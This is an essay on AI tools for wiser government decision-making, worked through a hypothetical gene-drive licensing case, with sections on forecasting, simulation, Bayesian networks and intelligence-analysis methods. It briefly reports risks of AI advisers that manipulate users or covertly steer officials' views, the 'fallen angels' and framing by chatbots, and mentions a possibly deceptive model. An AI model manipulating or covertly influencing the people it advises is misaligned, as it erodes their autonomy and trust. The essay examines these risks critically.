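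Other officials do want to know whether policies work. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would spend their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. In a second experiment, mayors who learned that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes were about ten percentage points more likely to introduce the letters. These findings count against a strong reading of Hanson, but tax reminders are an easy case because they are cheap, bring in money and don't threaten anyone's pet project.

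People who change their minds may also change them by the wrong amount. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, showed evaluation results to policymakers, practitioners and researchers through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The policymakers began more optimistic and more certain about the programmes, though they said they knew less about them. Participants updated more on good news than on bad, and paid little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. If officials treat forecasts the same way, they will ignore much of a forecaster's careful work on uncertainty.

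Nobody has yet shown experimentally whether giving a government good forecasts improves its decisions. During the 2026 dispute Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting research results, said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but she has not reported a result. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a design she could adapt, in which researchers gave macroeconomic forecasts to a random subset of firms and asked six months later what the firms had done. Governments would be harder to study, because ministries are few and rarely face the same decision twice.

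### Which failures better tools could fix

Asking the wrong question is the most promising failure to work on. If officials don't know which risks to examine, an AI adviser that proposed good questions could help even if its forecasts were no better than existing ones. It could similarly help by clarifying officials' options. Telling the gene drive minister that there is a 30% chance of mosquitoes crossing the border gives them little to act on. It would be more useful to say that an island trial cuts the chance to 3% and delays the programme by two years.

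AI could also explain a forecast in terms that an official's private office would let through, and show where advisers disagree. It could do little about the lack of an owner, which closed the US market, because someone senior still has to budget for the tool and make it part of the routine. The cities' experience suggests that a tool added to documents officials already produce would last longer than a separate website.

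Some leaders don't want to know a project's chances of success. Better advice may even make them more reluctant to ask, since a more convincing warning is more dangerous to have on file. Private AI advice might reduce this fear, because a manager could ask without colleagues finding out. But it would help only managers who are curious and afraid of embarrassment, not those who have already decided.

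Outsiders may have more influence on such leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, which would let a newspaper or an opposition party publish its own estimate of whether a project will be late. Ignoring a public forecast is riskier for a minister than ignoring a private one, at least if voters care, but so far there is little evidence that they do.

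## What would a wise AI adviser do?

Officials seem to want help with questions and options more than another probability estimate. Several people have designed AI advisers for this, mostly in essays and sketches, but also in a few prototypes. The largest set of designs comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of tools that near-term AI could run. Other designs come from runners-up in the AI Impacts competition.

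The gene drive decision can show how the designs differ. Suppose forecasters give the altered mosquitoes a 30% chance of crossing the border within ten years. The minister asks an AI adviser whether to license a national release this spring or refuse.

### Changing the question

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, two of the runners-up, want AI government advisers that answer the questions people should have asked as well as the ones they did. Such an adviser might bring up the island trial, or whether anyone has told the neighbouring country.

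In the summary that AI Impacts published, the system takes on more of the work over time. At first it mostly summarises and clarifies what human experts think. It might flag that the ministry's lawyers are assuming officials could recall the mosquitoes, which the ecologists know to be false. Later it guides and reframes the conversation, perhaps by getting the group to discuss an agreement with the neighbours before dates. Eventually the expert conversation may take place largely among machines, with the minister reading the result. Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley want organisations that already advise governments, such as RAND, to start building these systems now and expand them as they collect data and AI improves.

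In *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?*, RAND researcher Hollywood (2025) describes something close to the early stages. He suggests that AI could prepare better drafts for policy workshops and revise them while the participants are still talking.

The last stage looks much riskier than the first. Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley assume that developers gradually fix the faults that make AI a poor adviser, including invented facts, systematic bias and false accounts of its own reasoning. If that assumption fails early on, an ecologist can complain that the summary misstates her view, but by the last stage there may be no ecologist involved to correct it. Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for better decisions, but thought the proposal was too vague to make them much easier to build.

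Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One design, a "deep briefing" system, starts with a short conversation about what the user cares about and reads their email and files for context. It then looks for precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they have, generates options and tries to find their weak points. The user gets a short brief with the best options, the trade-offs between them and a confidence level for each point, and can expand any part or change an assumption and run the analysis again. Forethought expects two difficulties. Much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, so it may never reach the system, and language models do worse the more a case depends on its details.

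Ordinary chatbots could already do some of this, but in spring 2026 they mostly didn't. For Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a researcher wrote four requests for advice and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers the researcher had hoped for. In one request, the head of an AI company says that the safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceptive, and that competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The chatbots gave detailed strategic analyses but rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision. The researcher wanted them to ask what evidence would make the executive stop, and to suggest options between pausing and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause with fixed criteria or a call to the rival companies. This was one person's opinion of four sets of answers, after a couple of days' work,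 and newer models may do better.

An adviser that questions everything would be irritating. The note proposes that the adviser reframe a question only if the user would be thankful, either now or in hindsight, and interrupt more freely when more is at stake. If the user says there is no time to rethink the process, the adviser should answer the original question. The note also recommends that advisers mention benefits to society that the user has ignored, which could easily turn into preaching or covert influence. To guard against this, the adviser would openly label such points as separate from the request. That helps, but the points would still reflect somebody's idea of what is good for society, and thousands of officials using a popular chatbot might hear the same ones.

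A system can also fail to ask for missing information even when it was designed to. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes an AI service that uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions. Its developers had tested it extensively and designed it to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Yet in one reported case it left out a relevant threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether the threshold applied. Such an omission is harder to catch than an invented fact, because everything in the answer can be true.

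Officials can consult a general chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks for a summary of a complex policy area. The chatbot determines what the summary leaves out and what it presents as the consensus, and the official may not realise this.

### Simulating the decision hundreds of times

Once the island trial is on the list, the minister will want to know what each option could lead to. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on tools for strategic awareness describes a system that automates scenario planning, which organisations usually do in workshops that take a lot of expert time.

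The user describes a situation and a proposed action in ordinary language, and the system helps fill in the details. If the minister hasn't said whether the neighbours will hear about the release beforehand, the minister can specify this or have the system vary it from run to run. The system then identifies the main actors and background forces, and researches them if necessary. In this case, they might include the neighbouring government, farmers, a malaria charity and the rainy season.

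Language models then play the actors, as people would in a role-playing game. At each step the actors decide what to do, and another model, the game master, judges the results. If the neighbours threaten to close the border and the charity offers to pay for monitoring, the game master decides whether the offer calms them down. The system plays the story hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and where small changes made a large difference. The user can then ask "what if" questions.

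Suppose the system simulates the national release 400 times, and the minister warns the neighbours in a random half of the runs. The neighbours close the border in 12 of the 200 runs with a warning and 48 of the 200 without, so the warning looks like a turning point. Because the system chose the runs with a warning at random, the warning almost certainly made closures less likely in the simulation, but it might not do so in reality.

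Whether the simulation's result holds in the real world depends heavily on the game master. Forethought points out that the game master's systematic biases would contaminate everything that follows. The border closed in 15% of the 400 runs. Suppose the true chance is 40%, and the estimate is low because training text biased the game master toward portraying governments as reasonable. More runs wouldn't correct that bias. Going from 400 runs to 40,000 would cut the standard error from about 1.8 percentage points to about 0.18, but the estimate would still be about 25 points too low.

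Replaying historical cases would be a partial check. Forethought also suggests that good forecasts could inform the game master's decisions. This seems promising now that AI forecasts well, at least for steps that resemble ordinary forecasting questions.

Forethought thinks a basic version could be useful even without much validation, because scenario planning has always been meant more to broaden people's thinking than to predict. That is probably true of the turning points. But a minister who sees "15%" on a screen is likely to treat it as a forecast. Forethought also worries that people will trust these tools too much, and wants developers to publish where they perform well and badly.

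Forethought also worries that the tools could help people scheme. A company selling gene drives could run the same simulations to find out which official to pressure. If more computing power keeps improving foresight, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

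Forethought published the design as a sketch for others to build from. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* says that current AI is good enough for many tools of this general kind and that many people are building them. Elicit is an AI company, so it has some interest in saying this.

### Showing what an argument rests on

The minister's 30% may also need updating. Suppose a laboratory study finds that the altered mosquitoes survive cool nights, which they would have to do to cross the hills along the border. A prominent ecologist then warns that they will cross. The minister has to decide whether the study and the warning are two pieces of evidence or one.

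Paal Kvarberg, another runner-up, would use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim is a node, arrows link claims that depend directly on each other, and probabilities show how strongly they are connected. The minister's network has three nodes: the mosquitoes will cross ($C$), the study finds that they survive ($L$), and the ecologist gives a warning ($W$). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Nets* has a similar example, with a suspect's guilt, a knife at the scene and a detective's intuition.

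Say that the study would find survival 80% of the time if the mosquitoes are going to cross and 20% of the time if they aren't. For the ecologist's warning, the figures are 70% and 30%. If the ecologist reached that view without relying on the study, both arrows run from $C$, and

$$P(C \mid L, W) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.3} = 0.8$$

If the ecologist was only repeating the study, the arrow to $W$ runs from $L$ instead, and the warning adds nothing:

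| What the minister knows | Ecologist independent | Ecologist repeating the study |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 30% | 30% |
| Study | 63% | 63% |
| Study and warning | 80% | 63% |

If a minister would insist on the island trial above 70%, their decision should therefore depend on where one arrow starts. In a long memo, the study and the warning would probably look like two separate reasons for concern.

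Kvarberg wants AI to support or automate several steps in building and updating these networks, including connecting evidence to the claims a decision depends on. Users could then query the network to see how well the evidence supports a key premise. According to AI Impacts, he had already built and experimented with prototypes. Nguyen admired this but doubted that the tool would have a big impact.

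Others have built related tools. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for groups to build a network together. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* presents open-source software that explains a network's reasoning. *A Practical Tool for Mapping and Quantifying Belief Networks* presents a browser-based tool in which users can start with rough, qualitative influences. Its developer asks readers whether the simplifications are reasonable or "dangerously misleading".

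A Bayesian network with three nodes may need only five probabilities, but a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can need 1,024. Kvarberg acknowledges that these networks can daunt beginners. An AI system could fill in every number within seconds, but it would still be guessing, and a network full of guesses can look more rigorous than a paragraph that openly states its uncertainty.

A network like this also doesn't settle whether the neighbours' consent should matter. For arguments about values, a map of the debate may be more useful. Richard Yetter Chappell, also a runner-up, proposes that AI map every paper in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophy, by what it contributes and which papers it cites. Readers could see the main disagreements and any unanswered objections. Chappell hopes philosophers would earn credit for filling real gaps, not just for whatever they can get past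 referees.

Maximilian Noichl built a small version for the philosophy of AI, described in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*. The pilot began with 1,025 papers from an open archive and ten leading journals. One language model picked out phrases that might name a philosophical position. A second, GPT-4o, then recorded each position with a definition, a score from −1 (the author rejects it) to 1 (the author accepts it), and the passage supporting the score. This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl's program placed papers on similar subjects close together but, within each area, separated those that took opposite sides.

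The map looked sensible. Papers on the mind, on the moral status of AI and on its effects on society ended up in different regions, and supporters of the Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program isn't enough for understanding, clustered separately from its opponents. But Noichl gives no error rate for the extracted positions, and a map's regions can look plausible even when many individual papers are in the wrong place. A similar map of writing on gene drives could show the minister which arguments for seeking consent have gone unanswered. It wouldn't show which arguments are correct, and it would leave out anything unpublished.

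Noichl chose mapping because he doubted that the language models of 2024 could produce interesting philosophy themselves. Others are trying to build systems that can. *Deep Thinking in an Age of Artificial Thought* (University of Illinois Department of Philosophy, 2025) reports that Kevin Scharp and Benjamin Levinstein were combining more than 50 calls to AI systems to choose a topic, research it and write a publishable paper, though Scharp said they hadn't yet succeeded. If such systems succeed, maps may become more useful, since people will need a way to find what matters among the machine-written papers.

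### Catching a mistake before it happens

Suppose the minister decides on the island trial and promises to consult the neighbours first. Late one night, angry about a newspaper story, the minister drafts an email telling the neighbouring government that a national release will start on Monday. The week's analysis won't help unless someone looks at it before the minister sends the email.

Forethought designed its "guardian angel" for moments like this. It runs in the background of email, documents and chat, and keeps what it reads on the user's own device where possible. It looks for common mistakes, such as legal, financial or interpersonal ones, and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry. It also has information about the user's earlier commitments, including the promise to consult.

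The adviser's response depends on how serious the problem seems. It can do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with reasons. If the user has agreed to this, it can also alert someone they trust. For the minister, it might offer to hold the email until morning, rewrite it or send it to a colleague for a second opinion.

Forethought thinks none of this is obviously out of reach, but expects building it to be a major software project. It suggests starting with a plug-in that catches heated emails. A related sketch, "reflection scaffolding", describes an AI coach that mostly listens and helps users separate what they want from what they think they should want. Many people already use ordinary chatbots for something similar.

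False alarms could easily make a guardian angel useless. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a serious mistake, and the system catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of harmless messages. On average, 1,000 messages would produce about 20 false alarms and 0.9 correct warnings. Only about 4% of the warnings would be right, and most people would soon ignore them. For half the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Forethought likewise expects users to tolerate such a system only once it is very reliable.

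It also warns about "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. The two kinds may be hard to tell apart. Forethought wants the system to aim for what users will endorse later rather than what they feel like doing now, but a system could also meet that goal by changing what they endorse. Even an honest system might help people make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for everyone else.

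People also have to want the help. Forethought suspects that those who would gain most from reflection tools may be among the least likely to adopt them, and it is particularly concerned about powerful people in governments and AI companies. A minister who feels certain about the national release, for example, could turn the guardian angel off.

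## Can AI find the questions nobody has asked?

An AI system can hold back an angry email because its developers know that people send angry emails. But some of the worst mistakes are ones nobody has anticipated. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors didn't know how the disease spread, so they never considered whether the bowls could be dangerous.

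### Why an unlisted possibility is not just an unlikely one

Suppose a doctor had given a 0.1% chance to the hypothesis $H$ that the bowls were spreading the fever. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence $E$, is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If the pattern of infections was 1,000 times likelier under $H$ than otherwise, the doctor's estimate should have risen from 0.1% to about 50%. But a doctor who has never thought of $H$ has no $P(H)$ to put into the formula. Setting it to zero doesn't help, because the estimate would then stay at zero whatever the evidence.

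Scoring rules don't penalize the omission either. A Brier score is an average over the questions asked, so a forecaster could get a perfect score on 500 questions about ants, beds and fever even if nobody asked about the bowls. Underestimating a rare disaster barely worsens a forecaster's score, and leaving it off the list has no effect. An AI system trained only to improve its score would have no incentive to look for missing questions.

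### What should happen to the old probabilities

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) use the Panama case in *Reverse Bayesianism* to help motivate a formal theory of such discoveries. In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. If the minister can license the gene drive or refuse, and malaria can fall or not, there are $2^2 = 4$ states. In one of them, malaria falls only if the drive is licensed.

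The list can then grow in two ways. If someone realises that malaria could also move to another mosquito species, there are three possible consequences and $3^2 = 9$ states, five of them new. If someone thinks of the island trial, there are three actions and $2^3 = 8$ states, because each old state splits into one where the trial works and one where it doesn't. Panama was different because the doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not see that one could cause the other. In the model, discovering that link gives a positive probability to a state that people had treated as impossible.

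Karni and Vierø prove that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, the old possibilities should keep their relative odds. If $\pi$ is the probability before the discovery and $\pi^*$ the probability after it, then for any two old states $s$ and $s'$

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}$$

Suppose the island trial goes ahead and malaria barely falls. Ecologists think there is a 60% chance that the mosquitoes have become resistant to the drive and a 40% chance that the drive is spreading too slowly. Then someone suggests that a second species is carrying the disease, and everyone agrees to give this 20%. The other two share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before:

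| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 60% | 48% |
| Slow spread | 40% | 32% |
| Second species | not listed | 20% |

Resistance is still one and a half times as likely as slow spread. This seems right if the second species doesn't affect which of the other two explanations is better.

But the discovery often changes that comparison. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone whose partner claims to be working late but is then seen entering their best friend's house. The person suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the partner and the best friend might be planning a surprise birthday party, which makes it more plausible that they are just friends.

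Some made-up numbers show why the odds should change. Suppose a warm friendship was originally 20 times as likely as an affair. The lie and the visit would happen 60% of the time in an affair, but only 2% of the time between friends with no party to plan. The evidence favours an affair by 30 to 1, so the odds become 30 to 20, a 60% chance of an affair. Once the person thinks of the party, they might raise the 2% to 12%. The evidence then favours an affair by only 5 to 1, and the odds become 5 to 20, a 20% chance. Someone who kept the old odds would still think an affair was more likely.

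Steele and Stefánsson find the same effect when a discovery only splits existing possibilities more finely. In their example, a filmgoer thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language could be easy or hard. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so the language is probably easy. The filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, and so now thinks a thriller is more likely than a comedy.

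Defenders of the rule could reply that people in these cases first discover a possibility, which doesn't change the odds, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson consider this division artificial because the person receives no new evidence at the second stage. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides the process differently, arguing that theorists first need an account of how the set of possibilities changes, and only then a rule for assigning probabilities to the new set.

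The counterexamples seem more important than the rule for an AI adviser. When an adviser finds a new possibility, it should re-examine the evidence for the old ones, because simply scaling down their probabilities could preserve a mistake that the discovery exposed.

The theory also doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, so the 20% for the second species was an assumption. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's initial probabilities either. That is fair, but it gives the ecologists little help in choosing one.

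People can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. A later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016), models decision-makers who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely this is. Some philosophers add a catch-all to the list of possibilities, roughly "none of the above". A catch-all can be scored, unlike a missing question. If an adviser gives "something else" 10% on 200 questions and the true answer is unlisted in about 20 of them, the adviser is well calibrated about its own ignorance. A high probability of "something else" is a good reason to choose the island trial over a national release, which would be harder to undo, but it doesn't identify the bowls as something to check.

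### Points that reverse a plan

Most missing possibilities don't matter much, but some would overturn the case for a plan if people noticed them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these "crucial considerations." The mosquitoes in the bowls and Sagan's warning about asteroid deflection were both examples.

Suppose the gene drive would save 1,500 lives a year for ten years, or 15,000 in total. The minister's forecasters think the yearly figure could be off by 100 either way. Nobody has noticed that people build up some immunity to malaria through repeated infection and lose it when the disease is rare. If there is a 50% chance that the drive fails after ten years, and the returning disease would then kill an extra 40,000 people, the expected loss is 20,000 lives. Better forecasts of the first ten years would not have revealed this risk, which turns an expected gain of 15,000 lives into an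 expected loss of 5,000.

Someone might then point out that a stockpile of medicine could limit the extra deaths to 10,000. That would cut the expected loss to 5,000, and the plan would save 10,000 lives after all. A search that stops after finding one crucial consideration can therefore leave a minister more confident but no closer to the right decision.

### Laine on bad plans and wrong frames

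Rudolf Laine distinguishes two kinds of strategic error, planning badly and having the wrong frame. Astronomers had the wrong frame when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Correcting a frame is close to what Ruthenis calls finding a new ontology.

Planning is hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of eight steps, there are 100 million plans. Planners can narrow the search by learning from history which kinds of move tend to work, or by thinking in larger units, such as alliances instead of army divisions. When history has few similar cases, as with advanced AI, they have to work out the consequences from what they know about the parts of the situation.

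In 2024, Laine thought language models could already help with this by playing the other actors and making war games cheaper. He doubted that AI would soon do all the work, because other clever actors also have many options and are hard to predict.

He was much more pessimistic about frames. Huge numbers of people were using language models, yet he knew of no new concept, even one worth a decent research paper, that had come mainly from a model. He thought new paradigms were far harder to produce than papers, and new moral principles harder still. Bentham and Kant could check their principles against their own moral intuitions, and he thought it would be difficult to find such principles without those intuitions.

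Laine also worried that AI could make bad frames last longer. Astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre had to add more and more small circles, called epicycles, to account for the planets' paths. This complexity gave people a reason to look for a better model. If an AI assistant had added each circle automatically, perhaps nobody would have been frustrated enough to look for one. Similarly, if an AI system drafted a sensible exception to a ministry's rules for each new technology, officials might never notice that the rules needed rethinking.

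### What AI's discoveries in mathematics show

Laine's argument from the lack of new ideas no longer works. In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, which had been a central conjecture in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant of an $n \times n$ table takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with $n$. Anthropic's proof establishes that the permanent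 needs at least

$$\exp\left(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\right)$$

operations, which is more than any polynomial. (The $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".) OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The same week, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, something Laine had not yet seen, while they checked and simplified the work.

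These results less clearly show skill at finding new frames. The best evidence that they do is that AI sometimes succeeded by departing from the experts' approach. Researchers had built a programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to answer a question that the VP ≠ VNP result settles, and neither proof uses it. AI also found the exact exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the answer was 2, but it is 9/4. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain problems are, and noticing a bad assumption is close to Cotton-Barratt's original example of wisdom.

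But people had already written down every one of these questions. The one about multiplying tables dates from the late 1960s. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also seem to end with diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes a "checklist" model of progress, in which mathematicians work through a list of famous problems, from an open-ended one, in which human purposes help determine what counts as progress. AI's known successes mostly fit the checklist model.

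The mathematician Tao (2026) offers a reason for this in *Math 2.0*. Proofs suit machine learning because a computer can check them, they need no experiments, and there is plenty of written mathematics to learn from. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof but not on which mathematics is interesting. Tao thinks AI still does much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Finding the minister's missing question has all three difficulties, and a computer can't check that a question was worth asking the way it can check a proof.

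But people have a poor record of predicting which work will still need them. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy's view that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. Less than a month later, Khanna and his colleagues credited AI with all their main ideas. The claim about promising questions could also prove wrong. For now, the mathematical results make it much more plausible that AI can produce a new concept when given a fixed target, but they are only weak evidence that it can choose the target.

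### When every adviser has the same idea

An adviser that finds good questions is less useful if every other adviser finds the same ones. Laine feared that text from language models would stay closer to the human average than human writing does, so people would find fewer unusual ideas in what they read.

Suppose each AI adviser has a 30% chance of noticing the problem with immunity. If five advisers think independently, the chance that at least one notices is

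$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If all five think alike, it is still 30%. A minister who consults five products and hears no objection may feel much safer than they should.

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a small piece of evidence on whether different AI systems approach problems in similar ways. The proofs came from rival companies on the same day and, from what Aaronson had understood so far, used similar techniques. Both seem to compress the problem in some elaborate way before the diagonalisation. The companies' systems may work alike, or there may be only one fairly short route to the proof. Such overlap does little harm in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, but it matters more in a search for overlooked dangers, because a second adviser adds nothing if it lists the same dangers as the first.

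A better test would give several models the information people had before they discovered a problem, such as the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, and count how many models raised the problem without being asked about it. The models' training data would have to exclude anything about the discovery, which is hard to arrange if the discovery is famous.

People share blind spots too, and intelligence agencies have procedures for making analysts imagine what they would otherwise overlook. AI advisers that resemble one another could still help if their blind spots differ from people's. If the minister's staff and an AI adviser each have a 30% chance of noticing the immunity problem, and their blind spots are unrelated, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will notice it. The staff should probably write their own list before they look at the AI's, because otherwise they may soon come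 to share its blind spots.

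## What does intelligence analysis teach about structured reasoning?

Intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to make judgment more reliable by giving analysts procedures, called structured analytic techniques, that are meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. Many ideas for wise AI amount to giving a machine similar procedures, so the agencies' experience is relevant. That experience isn't very encouraging, because the best-known technique has done poorly in experiments.

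### Heuer's case for procedures

Much of the case for these techniques comes from Richards Heuer. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he was an operations officer from 1951 to 1975 and then worked on analytic methods until 2016, first as an employee and later as a consultant. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles based on cognitive psychology that he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

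Heuer thought that analysts tend to reach a conclusion because some evidence supports it, and then change their minds too little when that evidence turns out to be wrong. Psychologists call the general tendency to favour existing beliefs confirmation bias. Heuer's remedy was to have analysts write down their reasoning in a form that makes them consider alternatives. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he also warned that assumptions may influence a conclusion more than evidence does, especially assumptions about what another country sees as its national interest.

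Structured analytic techniques were optional for US intelligence agencies until 2004, when Congress passed a law requiring them after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes three families of these techniques.

Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to inspect. In a key assumptions check, for example, the gene drive minister's staff would list all the assumptions behind their advice, such as that the neighbours want to end malaria, and ask what supports each one. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view. The minister might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the release, or have two teams argue for opposite conclusions. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and writing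 alternative scenarios, are supposed to produce possibilities that nobody has considered.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Heuer's best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which is usually classed as diagnostic. Suppose the minister announces the release and the neighbouring government moves soldiers to the border. Analysts using ACH would go through eight steps:

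1. List all the possible explanations, worded so that only one can be true. The soldiers might be on a routine exercise or preparing to close the border.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking the evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable.
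4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. Tents would go, because soldiers need them either way. Add or combine hypotheses if necessary.
5. Count the inconsistent marks under each hypothesis, with two points for a strong inconsistency, and ignore the consistent ones. The hypothesis with the fewest points is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong.
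7. Report the conclusion and explain why the other hypotheses lost.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The fifth step, the unusual one, resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper had universal claims in mind, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. But analysts mostly deal with claims about particular events, which a single observation rarely rules out.

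In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". He also recommended it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail of what analysts considered.

### Where the matrix departs from probability theory

Suppose that nine times out of ten, soldiers at this border are on an exercise. These soldiers have brought roadblocks, which happens in 40% of exercises and 80% of border closures. An analyst could reasonably mark the roadblocks as inconsistent with an exercise, since most exercises don't involve them, and consistent with a closure. ACH then favours a closure by one point to zero. Bayes' rule gives a very different answer:

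$$P(\text{exercise} \mid \text{roadblocks}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.82$$

| | Exercise | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of roadblocks | 40% | 80% |
| Inconsistency points | 1 | 0 |
| Probability afterwards | 82% | 18% |

The roadblocks should raise the analyst's estimate of the probability of a closure, but an exercise is still more than four times as likely. It would take four independent observations of this strength to make a closure more likely than an exercise. ACH goes wrong because none of its steps has the analyst estimate how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

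Adding a row for the history of exercises would improve the analysis. But if the analyst marked the history as simply inconsistent with a closure, the score would be one point each. ACH would then rate the two hypotheses as equally likely, because it gives a nine-to-one record no more weight than a two-to-one clue.

Ignoring consistent evidence causes a separate problem. Suppose the analyst makes five independent observations, each with a 95% chance of occurring in an exercise and a 55% chance in a closure. Together they favour an exercise by about 15 to 1. But each one looks consistent with both hypotheses, so they add no points, and the analyst may even delete them in step four.

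The ratings are also vague, so analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, and that three count somewhat more strongly against B. All of them count five points against A. An analyst who readily gives two points for a strong inconsistency will count six against B and prefer A. One who is reluctant to give two points will count three against B and prefer B. The third might count five against B and call it a tie.

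### Fifty analysts and four tribes

These flaws might not matter much if ACH still led people to think more carefully. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested this in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019) with fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned half to take the usual half-day ACH course and then use the method. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

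The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which features the man had. For example, he was under 40, which was true of 90% of the Conda but 10% of the Acanda. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a correct answer.

The numbers in the puzzle also show what ACH would have concluded if someone had applied it without mistakes. The table counts one point against a tribe whenever the man's value for a feature is found in fewer than half its members:

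| Tribe | Share of population | Inconsistency points | Probability ignoring population shares | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

Counting this way produces a three-way tie for first and puts the Dengo last, although they are the second most likely. Giving two points to the features with only a 10% chance doesn't break the tie. Someone who used the features perfectly but forgot the population shares would choose the Acanda, who are the least likely.

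Nine of the 25 ACH analysts chose the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing at random would have produced about six correct answers in either group. Twenty of the ACH analysts had ties in their rankings, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts whose rankings Dhami and colleagues could compare. Only three ACH analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts, so the course may have drawn attention away from the most important information.

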